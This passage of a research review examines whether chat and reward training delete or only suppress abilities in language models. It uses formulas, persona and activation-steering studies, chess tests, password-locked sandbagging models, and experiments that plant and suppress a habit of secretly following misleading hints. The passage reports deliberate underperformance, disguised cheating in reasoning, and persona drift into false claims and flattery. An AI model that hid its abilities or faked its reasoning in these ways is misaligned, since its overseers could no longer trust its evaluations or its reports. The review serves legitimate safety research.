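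*q*(*y* | *x*) = *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*) · exp( *R*(*x*, *y*)/*β* ) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(*R*/*β*).

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the starting model gives with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The first earns a reward of 0 and the second −10, and *β* is 2. The second answer's weight becomes 0.4 × exp(−10/2), or about 0.0027, while the first keeps its weight of 0.6. Dividing by their sum gives the second answer a probability of about 0.45%.

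A user would still see the answer about once in 224 attempts. No finite reward can reduce its probability to zero, although a weaker penalty can make it negligible. With *β* at 0.5, the same reward lowers it to about one in 700 million.

Answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds, so if every answer to a question about French history earns the same reward, the ideal model answers it exactly as it did before training. In the ideal case, training suppresses answers without deleting anything, because multiplying each probability by exp(−*R*/*β*) and rescaling restores the original distribution.

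### How real training can overwrite

A real network can't set each probability separately, because it uses the same weights for every prompt, and the penalty limits side effects only on the prompts used in training. On other prompts, the model may drift without penalty, and the random jitter that Luo and colleagues described can degrade representations that the training doesn't use.

Sampling is another source of error. Training estimates both the reward and the penalty from answers that the model produces. Once an answer has fallen to a probability of 0.45%, most batches won't include it. If a noisy step then pushes it well below its ideal probability, training will have few samples with which to correct the error. Developers may also stop training long before the optimum, or set *β* so low that the starting model has little effect on the result.

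The formula also describes only the model's outputs, so a probability of 0.45% doesn't show whether the network has kept the skill behind the answer. The reversal is at least partly possible in practice. VentureBeat (2025) reported that a small amount of further training made an open-weight chat model continue text much like a base model again, but there was no control model to show how much of this behaviour was newly learned.

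### Eliciting a capability or creating one

The same formula underlies a position paper from May 2026, *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, in which Li and Liu argue that researchers should separate two explanations for an improved score after post-training. Post-training elicits a capability if it raises the probability of something the starting model could already produce. It creates a capability if it lets the model produce something it could not practically produce before.

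The word "practically" is necessary because a language model gives nearly every string of text some tiny probability. Li and Liu therefore define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Suppose a base model solves a maths problem in 2% of its attempts. It will nearly always fail in a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. If reward training raises the success rate to 60%, then on this definition it has only elicited the skill. In the ideal formula with *β* at 1, a reward advantage of about 4.3 for correct answers would produce that increase.

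They distinguish four cases. The model may already produce the behaviour reliably, so training only stabilises it. It may produce the behaviour rarely, so training amplifies it. It may be able to reach the behaviour only through a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, in which case reward alone won't help and training needs search, tools or feedback on partial work. Or it may be unable to produce the behaviour at all, so there is nothing to reward until it gets new information.

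Li and Liu argue that it is too coarse to say supervised fine-tuning only imitates while reinforcement learning discovers. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model can teach a model something new, and reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model may only amplify existing behaviour. They accept that reinforcement learning helps create capabilities when it is combined with search or interaction, but they credit the combination rather than the reward.

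Li and Liu's test depends on a sampling budget, and they don't claim that there is one correct way to measure accessible support. A skill that appears once in 10,000 samples counts as accessible with a budget of 100,000 samples but not with a budget of 100. The test also measures only a model's outputs. If a network still encoded a skill but never showed it in any number of samples, the skill would be outside the network's accessible support but only suppressed in the sense used here. Li and Liu's test could then count training that restored the skill as creating it, even though a linear probe would have found it beforehand.

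### Less varied answers and a narrower geometry

Reward training makes a model's answers less varied, a loss that a single attempt per question doesn't reveal. In the two-answer example, the starting model splits its replies almost evenly, while the trained model gives one answer 99.55% of the time. The effective number of answers, calculated as the exponential of the entropy, falls from 1.96 to 1.03.

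Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, applied the same calculation to a network's internal activity. They recorded the last layer's activity at the final token of many texts and found the independent directions along which it varies. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of the total variance along direction *i*, the effective rank is

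RankMe = exp( −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub> )

Four directions with equal shares of the variance give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

In one study of the post-training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation spread the model's internal activity over more directions. They improved performance on data similar to the training data but made the model less robust on dissimilar data. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check such as a unit test supplies the reward, instead compressed the activity into fewer directions. It brought the model's behaviour closer to what the reward favoured but reduced the variety of its answers.

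The study measured performance with pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. With a large *k*, this can reveal a loss of ability that a single attempt misses. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 20% of its attempts, and after training always solves the first and never the second. Its average pass rate rises from 20% to 50% with one attempt, but falls from over 99% to 50% with 32.

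Lower variety doesn't show that the network has lost the unused solutions. The last layer's activity directly determines the next token, so a narrower range of outputs should narrow the geometry there, even if earlier layers are unchanged. Effective rank also measures how evenly variance spreads across directions, not what they encode. In the example with a rank of 1.2, each of the three minor directions could still carry a feature that a linear probe reads perfectly.

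## Prompts that take a chat model outside its usual role or format

Chat training changes a model's answers most reliably on prompts that resemble the training data. On other prompts the base model's behaviour can reappear, sometimes after only a change of layout. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model closed the quotation marks and continued with the settings of a Python notebook, which is plausible if the sentence came from such a file. Marks and colleagues, who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, report that chat-trained models usually continue non-conversational text much as base models do.

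### A mixture weighted by the prompt

A simple way to explain this is to treat the model as a mixture of several ways of continuing a text. Suppose there are only two, the old behaviour from pretraining and the new behaviour from post-training. The probability of a continuation *y* after a prompt *x* is then

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *w*(*x*) · *p*<sub>old</sub>(*y* | *x*) + (1 − *w*(*x*)) · *p*<sub>new</sub>(*y* | *x*)

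where *w*(*x*) is the weight of the old behaviour on that prompt. Changes in the weight are easiest to follow as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two weights:

ln( *w* / (1 − *w*) ) = *a*(*x*) − *s*(*x*)

Here *a*(*x*) measures how strongly the prompt favours the old behaviour, and *s*(*x*) is the shift that post-training adds. The training loss is computed only on the training inputs, so the shift is probably large on prompts like those and smaller elsewhere.

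In an invented example, two prompts both start at even odds, so *a* is 0. The first is a billing question much like the training data, and post-training shifts its log-odds by 6, which leaves the old behaviour with a weight of 1/(1 + e<sup>6</sup>), or 0.25%. The second is unlike anything in post-training, and its log-odds shift by only 0.5, which leaves the old behaviour with a weight of 1/(1 + e<sup>0.5</sup>), or 38%. A developer who tested only billing questions would see the old behaviour about once in 400 replies and might well conclude that it had gone, although it would still appear in more than a third of replies to the second prompt.

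The same arithmetic fits the ideal formula for reward training, in which a difference in reward multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(difference/*β*). A shift of 6 corresponds to a reward difference of 6*β*. This account would also explain why the fine-tuned assistants that Yunis and colleagues tested refused unfamiliar requests much less often than familiar ones. It might also explain why a model can seem to have forgotten a subject in one language but not in another.

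A prompt can also raise *a*. A worked example that is four times as probable under the old behaviour as under the new one adds ln 4, about 1.4, to the log-odds. Three such examples add 4.2, which on the billing question would raise the probability of the old behaviour from 0.25% to 14%. The model's own output has the same effect, because every word it produces becomes part of the text it continues. A reply that begins as a Python notebook will therefore probably stay one.

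The mixture is a model of the effect. Nobody has found two separate components inside a chat model, and nobody can read *w* directly from its parameters. The account is useful only if its predictions could fail, and some of them clearly could. If post-training changes only the weights of the mixture, a prompt that puts nearly all the weight on the old behaviour should bring back the base model's full performance. The French that Luo and colleagues trained away would fail this test, since its representations decayed after longer training. One weight should also govern all of the old behaviour, so a prompt that brings back the old style in 38% of replies should bring back the old skills in those same replies. If the style returned without the skills, the account would need more components, and with enough components it could fit any result.

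### The assistant as one character among many

Marks and colleagues propose a richer version, the persona selection model. To predict novels, interviews and forum threads, a network has to learn how a wide range of people and fictional characters write and talk. In their view, post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and the replies users see are mostly the network's predictions of what that character would say. They don't claim to have originated the idea, and they are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour it explains.

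Some of their evidence consists of odd behaviours that no developer would have trained for. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", presumably because most explanations of human appetite in its pretraining data had human writers. They also describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements such as "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", with no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German. It had already learned German in pretraining, and the new statements determined which character used it.

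Marks and colleagues describe a Bayesian version of the mixture account, in which each training example is evidence about who is writing. Training then raises the weight of any author who would probably have given that answer. If every training answer were twice as probable from a helpful assistant as from any other author, nine answers would raise the log-odds of the assistant by 9 × ln 2, or about 6.2. The evidence would be about the character who replies in conversations, which would explain why training hardly affects a sentence about cats in a computer file.

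Marks and colleagues think the strict form of this view is too strong. For their best evidence against it, they wrote a user's message about a coin flip and cut it off just before the result. Heads meant a dice problem, which was among Claude Sonnet 4.5's most preferred tasks in Anthropic's earlier tests, and tails meant a harmful request, which was among its least preferred. Completing the user's side of a conversation is very unlike what post-training teaches, yet the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants with different tasks, the post-trained model consistently favoured the preferred task, while the base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

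If the base model also gave even odds on the first message, post-training had shifted the log-odds by ln 88, or about 4.5. That is about three-quarters of the shift of 6 used only for familiar prompts in the invented example. Distance from the training data is evidently a poor guide to the size of the shift, at least where strongly trained preferences are involved. Chat-trained models also decline to continue some extremely harmful texts that aren't conversations. In other cases the shift is too small, and safety training has failed on inputs unlike its training data.

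The strict view has a further problem. A network that only re-weighted its old predictions would need no new representations, but some sparse autoencoder features in chat models do not come from the base model. Base-model features usually carry over to the chat version, and Marks and colleagues cite one study in which fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Such features often relate to refusals, replies to false information or questions about the model's emotions. Marks and colleagues add that the true share could be higher, because current methods may find inherited features more easily than new ones.

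### Measuring the distance from the assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant character in the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts to elicit each one. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, the researchers averaged the activity at a middle layer over all the words of the replies, separately for full and partial role-play. This gave up to two vectors per role and between 377 and 463 per model.

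They then looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most. The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. One end had characters such as the bard and the ghost, and the other had the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant. When the models answered without a role, their average activity lay almost at the second end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as

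*v* = (average activity as the default assistant) − (average of the vectors for full role-play)

A reply's position on the axis is the component of its activity along *v*. A high value means the reply resembles the default assistant.

To see whether the axis existed before chat training, Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma transcripts written by the chat version. The main directions were almost identical in the two models. Because both models processed the same text, this shows that the base model already distinguished between the characters, but not that it could have played them as well. The researchers also added the chat models' axis to the activity of the base versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B, then had them complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The researchers conclude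 that the axis mostly comes from helpful human characters in pretraining and later acquires other associations, such as being an AI.

To find out which conversations move a model along the axis, they used other language models to play the users. Each pairing of model and simulated user had 100 conversations of each of four kinds, with at most 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it when the user talked about emotional troubles, as in therapy, or pressed them on the nature of AI. All three models did this with all three simulated users. In one conversation, Qwen began with cautious answers about its own awareness and ended by telling the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

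Lu and colleagues also tested whether a user's message predicted where the reply would fall. They fitted a linear regression to numerical summaries of the meaning of 15,000 messages. The summaries explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only 10% of the variance in how far it moved from the previous one. Requests for a checklist, an edit or a technical explanation kept the model near the assistant end. Emotional confessions, demands that the model describe its inner experience and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away.

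This fits the idea that the current prompt sets the weights of the mixture. However, a user writes each message in reply to the whole conversation, so the latest message reflects some of the history. The users were also simulated, and the three models are smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Small internal edits had similar effects. Told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers pushed its activity away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. They could also hold a model in place by setting a minimum *τ* for its position on the axis:

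*h* ← *h* − *v* · min( ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0 )

Here *h* is the activity at one layer and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is its position along *v*. For example, if *v* has length 1 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 3*v* to an activity at position 2, which moves it to position 5. It leaves activity already above position 5 unchanged. Applying this limit to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful replies in a safety test by nearly 60% without an overall loss on four tests of ability.

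The axis measures which kind of character a reply resembles, which depends more on manner than on ability. Drift along it is good evidence that chat training leaves many pretrained characters accessible, but much weaker evidence about whether a particular skill, such as translating Welsh, survives.

### Whether GPT-5 could still hold back advice

A change in manner can look like a lost skill when a new model replaces an old one. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, scored models on conversations in which a simulated user needed emotional support. One of their nine scales, advice restraint, rates from 1 to 10 whether a model avoids rushing to advise someone who wants to be heard. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower on advice restraint than the older GPT-4.1, by far the largest fall among 26 comparisons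 of successive models. The average over all nine scales fell by only 0.32, so it would have hidden the change.

In May 2026 they reported a test of whether GPT-5 had lost the skill or merely stopped using it. They ran 30 scenarios with an ordinary system prompt for a supportive conversation, and again with an added instruction to reflect the user's feelings and not advise unless asked. The instruction raised GPT-5's score by 3.46 points, to 9.32, which was higher than GPT-4.1's score without it. GPT-4.1 gained 0.75 points, which could be chance.

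The main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two further judges confirmed GPT-5's improvement but put it at less than half the size:

| Judge | GPT-5's gain from the instruction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.46 | 2.71 to 4.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.67 | 1.23 to 2.10 |
| GLM-5 | 1.50 | 0.94 to 2.11 |

Huang and colleagues think the main judge scored GPT-5's ordinary replies unusually low. The comparison with GPT-4.1 also needs some care because the scale stops at 10. GPT-5 started at 5.86. If the earlier gap of 2.44 applied here, GPT-4.1 started at about 8.3 and could have gained at most 1.7 points.

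Huang and colleagues argue that a single instruction could not have restored a capability that was really gone, and they call the change a suppression induced by training. Their preferred explanation is that OpenAI rewarded helpfulness so heavily that the model solves problems when it should listen, but they describe this as "a hypothesis under test, not a proven cause". They are right to be cautious, because the test compares two finished models and cannot isolate any stage of their training. It also doesn't establish that GPT-5 was built from GPT-4.1's weights, so "stopped using" may describe a difference between two models more than a change within one.

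The instruction "don't advise unless asked" also makes restraint easier, because it replaces most of the judgement about when a person wants advice with a rule. The result shows convincingly that GPT-5 can hold back when told to. Showing that it retained GPT-4.1's sense of when to hold back would require a subtler prompt, and scenarios in which the right response is to offer unrequested advice.

### Chess in the form of a game record

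Chess is an older, harmless example in which the prompt changed mainly in format. In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a text instead of taking turns in a chat. It played chess well, although until then programs had needed to be designed for games to do so, as Carlini (2023) points out in *Playing chess with large language models*. In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight tested 13 language models against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest setting. According to rauno's summary in *rauno's shortform*, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did far better than any of the others, including newer chat models from OpenAI.

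Chess players usually store games as plain text, with the players' names, their ratings and the result followed by the moves in order, such as "1. d4 d5 2. c4 c6". Willison (2024) reports in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* that OpenAI has said GPT-4's pretraining data included games in this format, but only those with players rated 1800 or higher, the level of a strong club player. A model that continues such a record is doing almost exactly what it did in pretraining, unlike a chat model that is asked for the next move.

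Dynomight then tried to make the chat format more like a game record. The two changes that helped GPT-4o most were including three examples of a move list with a valid next move, and making the model repeat all the moves so far before adding its own. With both changes, it played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. GPT-4o beat that model in one game from these tests, hosted on the chess website Lichess (2024), though a single game proves little. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes a similar method in which the user supplied the full game record before each move. ChatGPT then kept up a game for 30 moves at roughly the level of a decent club player playing blindfolded.

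On the mixture account, a question puts most of the weight on an assistant who chats about chess, while a game record shifts it towards the games of strong players. But repeating the moves may also help because it gives the network more computation in which to work out where the pieces are, which the list of moves doesn't state. rauno mentions an earlier finding that GPT-4 lost many games against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because it proposed illegal moves, which suggests that it was losing track of the board. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the extra computation, without any change in the character or style that the model was continuing.

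Chat training doesn't always hide chess ability. rauno noted that the gap between base and chat versions was much smaller in other companies' models. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on chess than its base version and was better at giving answers in the required format. Perhaps Qwen's pretraining included fewer good games, so it had less chess ability to hide.

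In a more recent experiment, reported in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (October 2026), models played against Stockfish and received the current position and a list of all legal moves at every turn, so they no longer had to reconstruct the board from memory. With its ordinary prompt, a Qwen model rarely made an illegal move but was often checkmated. Losing track of the board was therefore not this model's main obstacle, and giving it the position and the legal moves did not make it good at choosing among them.

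### Revived or supplied

The prompt may have supplied the skill in these results rather than restored a suppressed one, either through its examples or by describing the behaviour in enough detail. This explanation is more plausible for advice restraint, where the instruction practically states the right answer, than for chess. Three examples of legal moves contain hardly any information about strategy, so they could not teach a model to play at the level of a club player. They could still teach it the reply format, without which a model may lose games it had the ability to win.

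Fine-tuning can teach a model chess, so good play after fine-tuning is weaker evidence that the model gained the skill in pretraining. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on positions paired with the best move and reported a rating of 1788 in matches against Stockfish. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which small pretrained models that learned to solve difficult chess puzzles appeared to acquire the ability from scratch.

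An experiment could decide between the two explanations by testing two models that differ only in whether their pretraining data included chess games. Each model would play with an ordinary chat prompt and again with a prompt written as a game record. Suppose the success rate against a weak opponent rises from 10% to 60% for the model trained on the games, and from 10% to 15% for the other. The prompt alone then accounts for about 5 points of the first model's gain, and the remaining 45 depend on something it learned from the games in pretraining. If both models rose to 60%, the prompt alone would account for the improvement.

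It would be worth adding a third model, the base model that the first one came from. If the base model plays no better with the game record than the chat model does with an ordinary question, there was no extra skill for chat training to suppress. If it plays much better than the chat model when both are given the game record, the change of prompt has not recovered all of the lost skill, and chat training may have weakened the skill as well as hidden it.

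Neither the chess tests nor the advice test had a control of this kind. Huang and colleagues tried the instruction on GPT-4.1, which tests whether the instruction raises every model's score by the same amount. But GPT-4.1 already showed restraint, so its result can't show what the instruction does for a model that never had any. Chess is easier to test because its notation is distinctive enough for a simple filter to find most of the games in a collection of text, and a small model could learn to play from the games that remain in the other model's data.

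## Models with a planted skill, habit or fact that is then suppressed

The chess results are hard to interpret partly because outsiders don't know exactly what GPT-4o had learned before its chat training. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a skill, habit or fact in a model, or confirming that it is there, before suppressing it. They can then check whether a test finds what they know is there. The drawback is that they usually add the planted material, the suppression or both in short training runs at the end, whereas a model acquires most of its abilities over a long pretraining.

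### A skill behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. They count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, asking a model to imitate a professional translator is a reasonable way to test its French, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. Jain and colleagues use a broader definition, which also counts an answer that a middle layer encodes but no prompt brings out.

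To lock a model, they fine-tuned it to give a strong model's answer when a password appeared before and after a problem, and a much weaker model's answer when the password was absent. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the weak examples had some other sentence in its place, so that extra text alone would not unlock the model.

| Task | Problems | Model that they locked | Weak model that it learned to imitate |
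|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Solving maths problems | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B |
| Explaining the fault in a piece of code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B |

The researchers added the lock, but the model's ability to write code came mostly from pretraining. The locking data probably sharpened it a little, because the strong answers came from a copy of the same base model that the researchers had first fine-tuned on the task. The locked model still uses the ability when given the password, which proves that it is still there. But training on the locking data rewards the model for keeping the skill, much as the planted shortcut rewarded Jain and colleagues' networks for continuing to count *a*. These experiments can therefore show how well a test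 detects a skill that is certainly present, but not whether a skill survives training that doesn't reward it.

### How many demonstrations it took

Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models on correct solutions, without the password. On tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. A single solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the models must already have had nearly all of the recovered skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise.

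The recovery also spread beyond the subject of the demonstrations. Training on demonstrations from one area of maths restored performance in the others. In a model locked on both code and maths, demonstrations of one usually unlocked the other, even when each had its own password. This suggests the models had learned something closer to a general switch between good and poor answers than a separate lock for each subject.

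It worked less well in several cases:

- The models that explained faults in code never matched their performance with the password when they trained on reference explanations. They came very close when they trained on the strong model's own explanations, so the likely obstacle was that they couldn't imitate the reference answers well.
- Demonstrations from a mediocre model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below their hidden ability, however many demonstrations they received.
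- Reinforcement learning without demonstrations recovered most of the coding skill but did badly in maths, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B and almost never solved a problem.

The last failure follows from how one of the reinforcement learning methods works. In each round, the model attempts 640 problems, and the researchers train it on the best 64 attempts. If it solves 10% of the problems, all 64 can be correct. If it solves 1%, only about six are correct, and the other 58 train it to keep giving wrong answers. If it solves none, the reward gives no information about which attempts to reinforce, even though the skill is still in the network.

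### How the lock affects the test

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of finding hidden skills in language models. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could bring out the hidden skill, but steering the model's internal activity failed, and on code generation only fine-tuning worked.

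Le and colleagues think steering failed because the lock has a threshold. They found the direction in a model's activity that best separates its locked state from its unlocked state. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the locked state was at −28 along this direction and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy on school science questions stayed low until the position reached about +31, roughly 61% of the way from locked to unlocked, and then rose steeply. Removing the direction set the position to 0, only 29% of the way, and recovered 26% of the lost accuracy. Setting the position to its unlocked value recovered nearly all of it.

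The same edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap in eleven locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, while random directions recovered none of it. The threshold resembles the lowered bias in Samanta and colleagues' autoencoder, which hid a score that still distinguished inputs with the feature from those without it. However, the edit worked less well on some models and recovered only 44% of the gap in a locked Gemma model from *The Elicitation Game*.

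Changing the activity of a single layer does not undo every lock. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) made three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters underperform in four ways: a prompt, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and a password lock followed by Circuit Breakers, which pushes internal representations away from their old positions. All of them still answered well when the lock was open. Changing a single layer's activity restored the hidden accuracy in 28 of 33 runs with the first three locks, with a median recovery of 96%, but failed at every layer with Circuit Breakers.

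The password shows that Circuit Breakers had not deleted the skill, although that last result alone might suggest it had. But it doesn't show that Circuit Breakers preserves skills in general, because this training left the model's activity alone whenever the password was present.

Fine-tuning can also fail to reveal a hidden skill. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports the accuracy of two locked Mistral models after several kinds of test, and which test works best depends on how the model was locked.

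| Model and lock | Five worked examples in the prompt | LoRA fine-tuning | The paper's own edit to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, password | 57.8% | 39.2% | 52.3% |
| Chat model, password | 51.4% | 21.5% | 51.6% |
| Base model, Circuit Breakers | 26.8% | 55.2% | 57.1% |
| Chat model, Circuit Breakers | 28.1% | 34.0% | 39.2% |

On the password-locked models, fine-tuning recovered much less of the suppressed skill than a prompt with five examples did, and its results varied by about 11 or 12 points between trials. Greenblatt and colleagues, by contrast, found near-complete recovery with a handful of demonstrations. Anyone arguing that a skill is gone should therefore try more than one test.

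Tests can also wrongly suggest that a model has a hidden skill. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. A second team had to identify those two. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both, but it sometimes improved the other three as well, so a relearning test needs a control. Even with this method available, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly.

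### A habit of following planted hints

A developer may want to remove a habit rather than a skill. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted two bad habits, tried several ways to remove them, and then continued training to see whether the habits returned.

The first habit was cheating on multiple-choice questions. Of the 2,000 training examples, 80% included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a snippet of grading code or a claim that a senior researcher had given that answer. The rest had no hint and ordinary answers. The model learned to notice the hint partway through its reasoning, continue as though solving the problem, and then give the hinted answer.

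He and colleagues measured cheating on 200 new questions, each asked with and without a hint. The cheating rate is the share of questions a model answers correctly without the hint on which it switches to the planted wrong answer when given the hint. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the rate rose to 70.3%, or 64 of the 91 questions it answered correctly without a hint.

GPT-OSS-20B already switched to the planted answer 26.1% of the time before any of this training. Planting the habit strengthened this existing tendency, so a method that brings the rate below 26.1% has also reduced something the experimenters did not plant.

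To suppress the habit, He and colleagues used another 1,000 questions with misleading hints. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on sound reasoning and the right answer. Reinforcement learning sampled four answers per question, rewarding the right answer and penalising the hinted one. Gradient ascent, a standard unlearning method, raised the loss on the old cheating examples, while a second loss term preserved normal answers to questions without hints.

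Gradient ascent left the cheating rate at 44.7%, compared with 5.9% for supervised fine-tuning and 6.6% for reinforcement learning. It raises the loss on cheating answers but doesn't train the model to give any particular answer instead. In the smaller model Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent cut the cheating rate from 71.9% to 0.6%, but accuracy on questions with hints also fell, to 0.7%.

### Training from half-finished bad answers

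He and colleagues suspected that ordinary suppression is shallow because the model gets almost no practice at recovering from a bad start. Once it has mostly stopped cheating, nearly all of its sampled answers are honest. Their method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), saves cheating answers from the original model, cuts each one at a random point, and has the model in training continue from there. Training rewards a continuation that reaches the right answer and penalises one that reaches the hinted answer.

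It scores each continuation relative to others from the same starting point:

*A* = (*r* − *μ*)/*σ*

*r* is the continuation's reward, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose three of four continuations reach the right answer and earn +1, while one cheats and earns −1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so the honest continuations score +0.58 and the cheating one −1.73. If all four are honest, the standard deviation is zero, and PEARL discards the group because there is no reason to prefer one answer over another. Starting from half-finished bad answers makes mixed groups more common.

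PEARL cut the cheating rate on GPT-OSS-20B to 2.0%, with slightly better accuracy than the other methods. The difference from fine-tuning is only four or five answers per run on 200 questions, although He and colleagues averaged three runs. The comparison after further training is more informative.

One kind of further training repeated the original training to cheat, with up to 2,000 examples. The other used 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning unrelated to cheating, as a developer might do to improve a model. The table gives the cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

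| Suppression method | Before further training | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

He and colleagues also tested a supervised version. They cut off the same cheating answers partway, added a fixed sentence that changed course, and trained the model on the correct reasoning that followed. After 2,000 cheating examples, this model's rate was 35.4%, no better than that of plain fine-tuning. PEARL's advantage seems to depend on the model working out its own correction, because showing it half-finished bad answers was not enough to produce the same advantage.

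The rise after ordinary reasoning practice matters most for developers, because those examples contained no cheating. Something that encouraged the model to follow hints must have survived suppression. It may have been the planted habit or the 26.1% tendency that was there before.

Plain fine-tuning lasted longer than PEARL in one setting, on Qwen3-4B. Both methods had a cheating rate of about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the fine-tuned model cheated much less. He and colleagues attribute this to training data aimed directly at the narrow cue, which doesn't fully explain why fine-tuning on the same data was less durable on GPT-OSS-20B. Later training can also reduce cheating. Reinforcement learning alone had left Qwen3-4B's cheating rate at 74.8%, and training on the unrelated reasoning examples cut it to 5.2%.

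### A habit without a cue

The second habit had no particular trigger. He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with a subtly insecure program. Earlier work had shown that this can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, and here another language model judged 29.5% of answers to open-ended questions harmful or hostile. With no trigger to target, the researchers used 500 general examples of safe and helpful advice to suppress the habit. They then trained the suppressed models on insecure code again.

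This experiment includes the original GPT-OSS-20B trained on the same insecure code, a comparison missing from the cheating table. Each figure is the share of bad answers.

| Starting model | No further training | 2,000 insecure-code examples | 18,000 insecure-code examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, which never had the habit | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
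| Reinforcement learning after brief fine-tuning | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL after brief fine-tuning | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

Every suppressed model in the table picked up the habit more slowly than the original model, which had never had it. In Ebbinghaus's terms the saving is negative, and under a strict reading of the relearning test the habit would count as deleted. But the original model had not been trained on the 500 examples of safe advice, which probably made the suppressed models slower to pick up the habit. A fairer control would give the original model the same safety examples first. If it then picked up the habit just as slowly when trained on insecure code, the slow return would reflect the safety training and show little about whether any of the old habit remained.

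A separate language model awarded PEARL's rewards in this experiment and judged the final answers, so the trained model might have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. When He and colleagues repeated the evaluation with three other judges, they got the same ordering. Training on unrelated reasoning didn't bring this habit back in any of the models.

### Facts about an invented world

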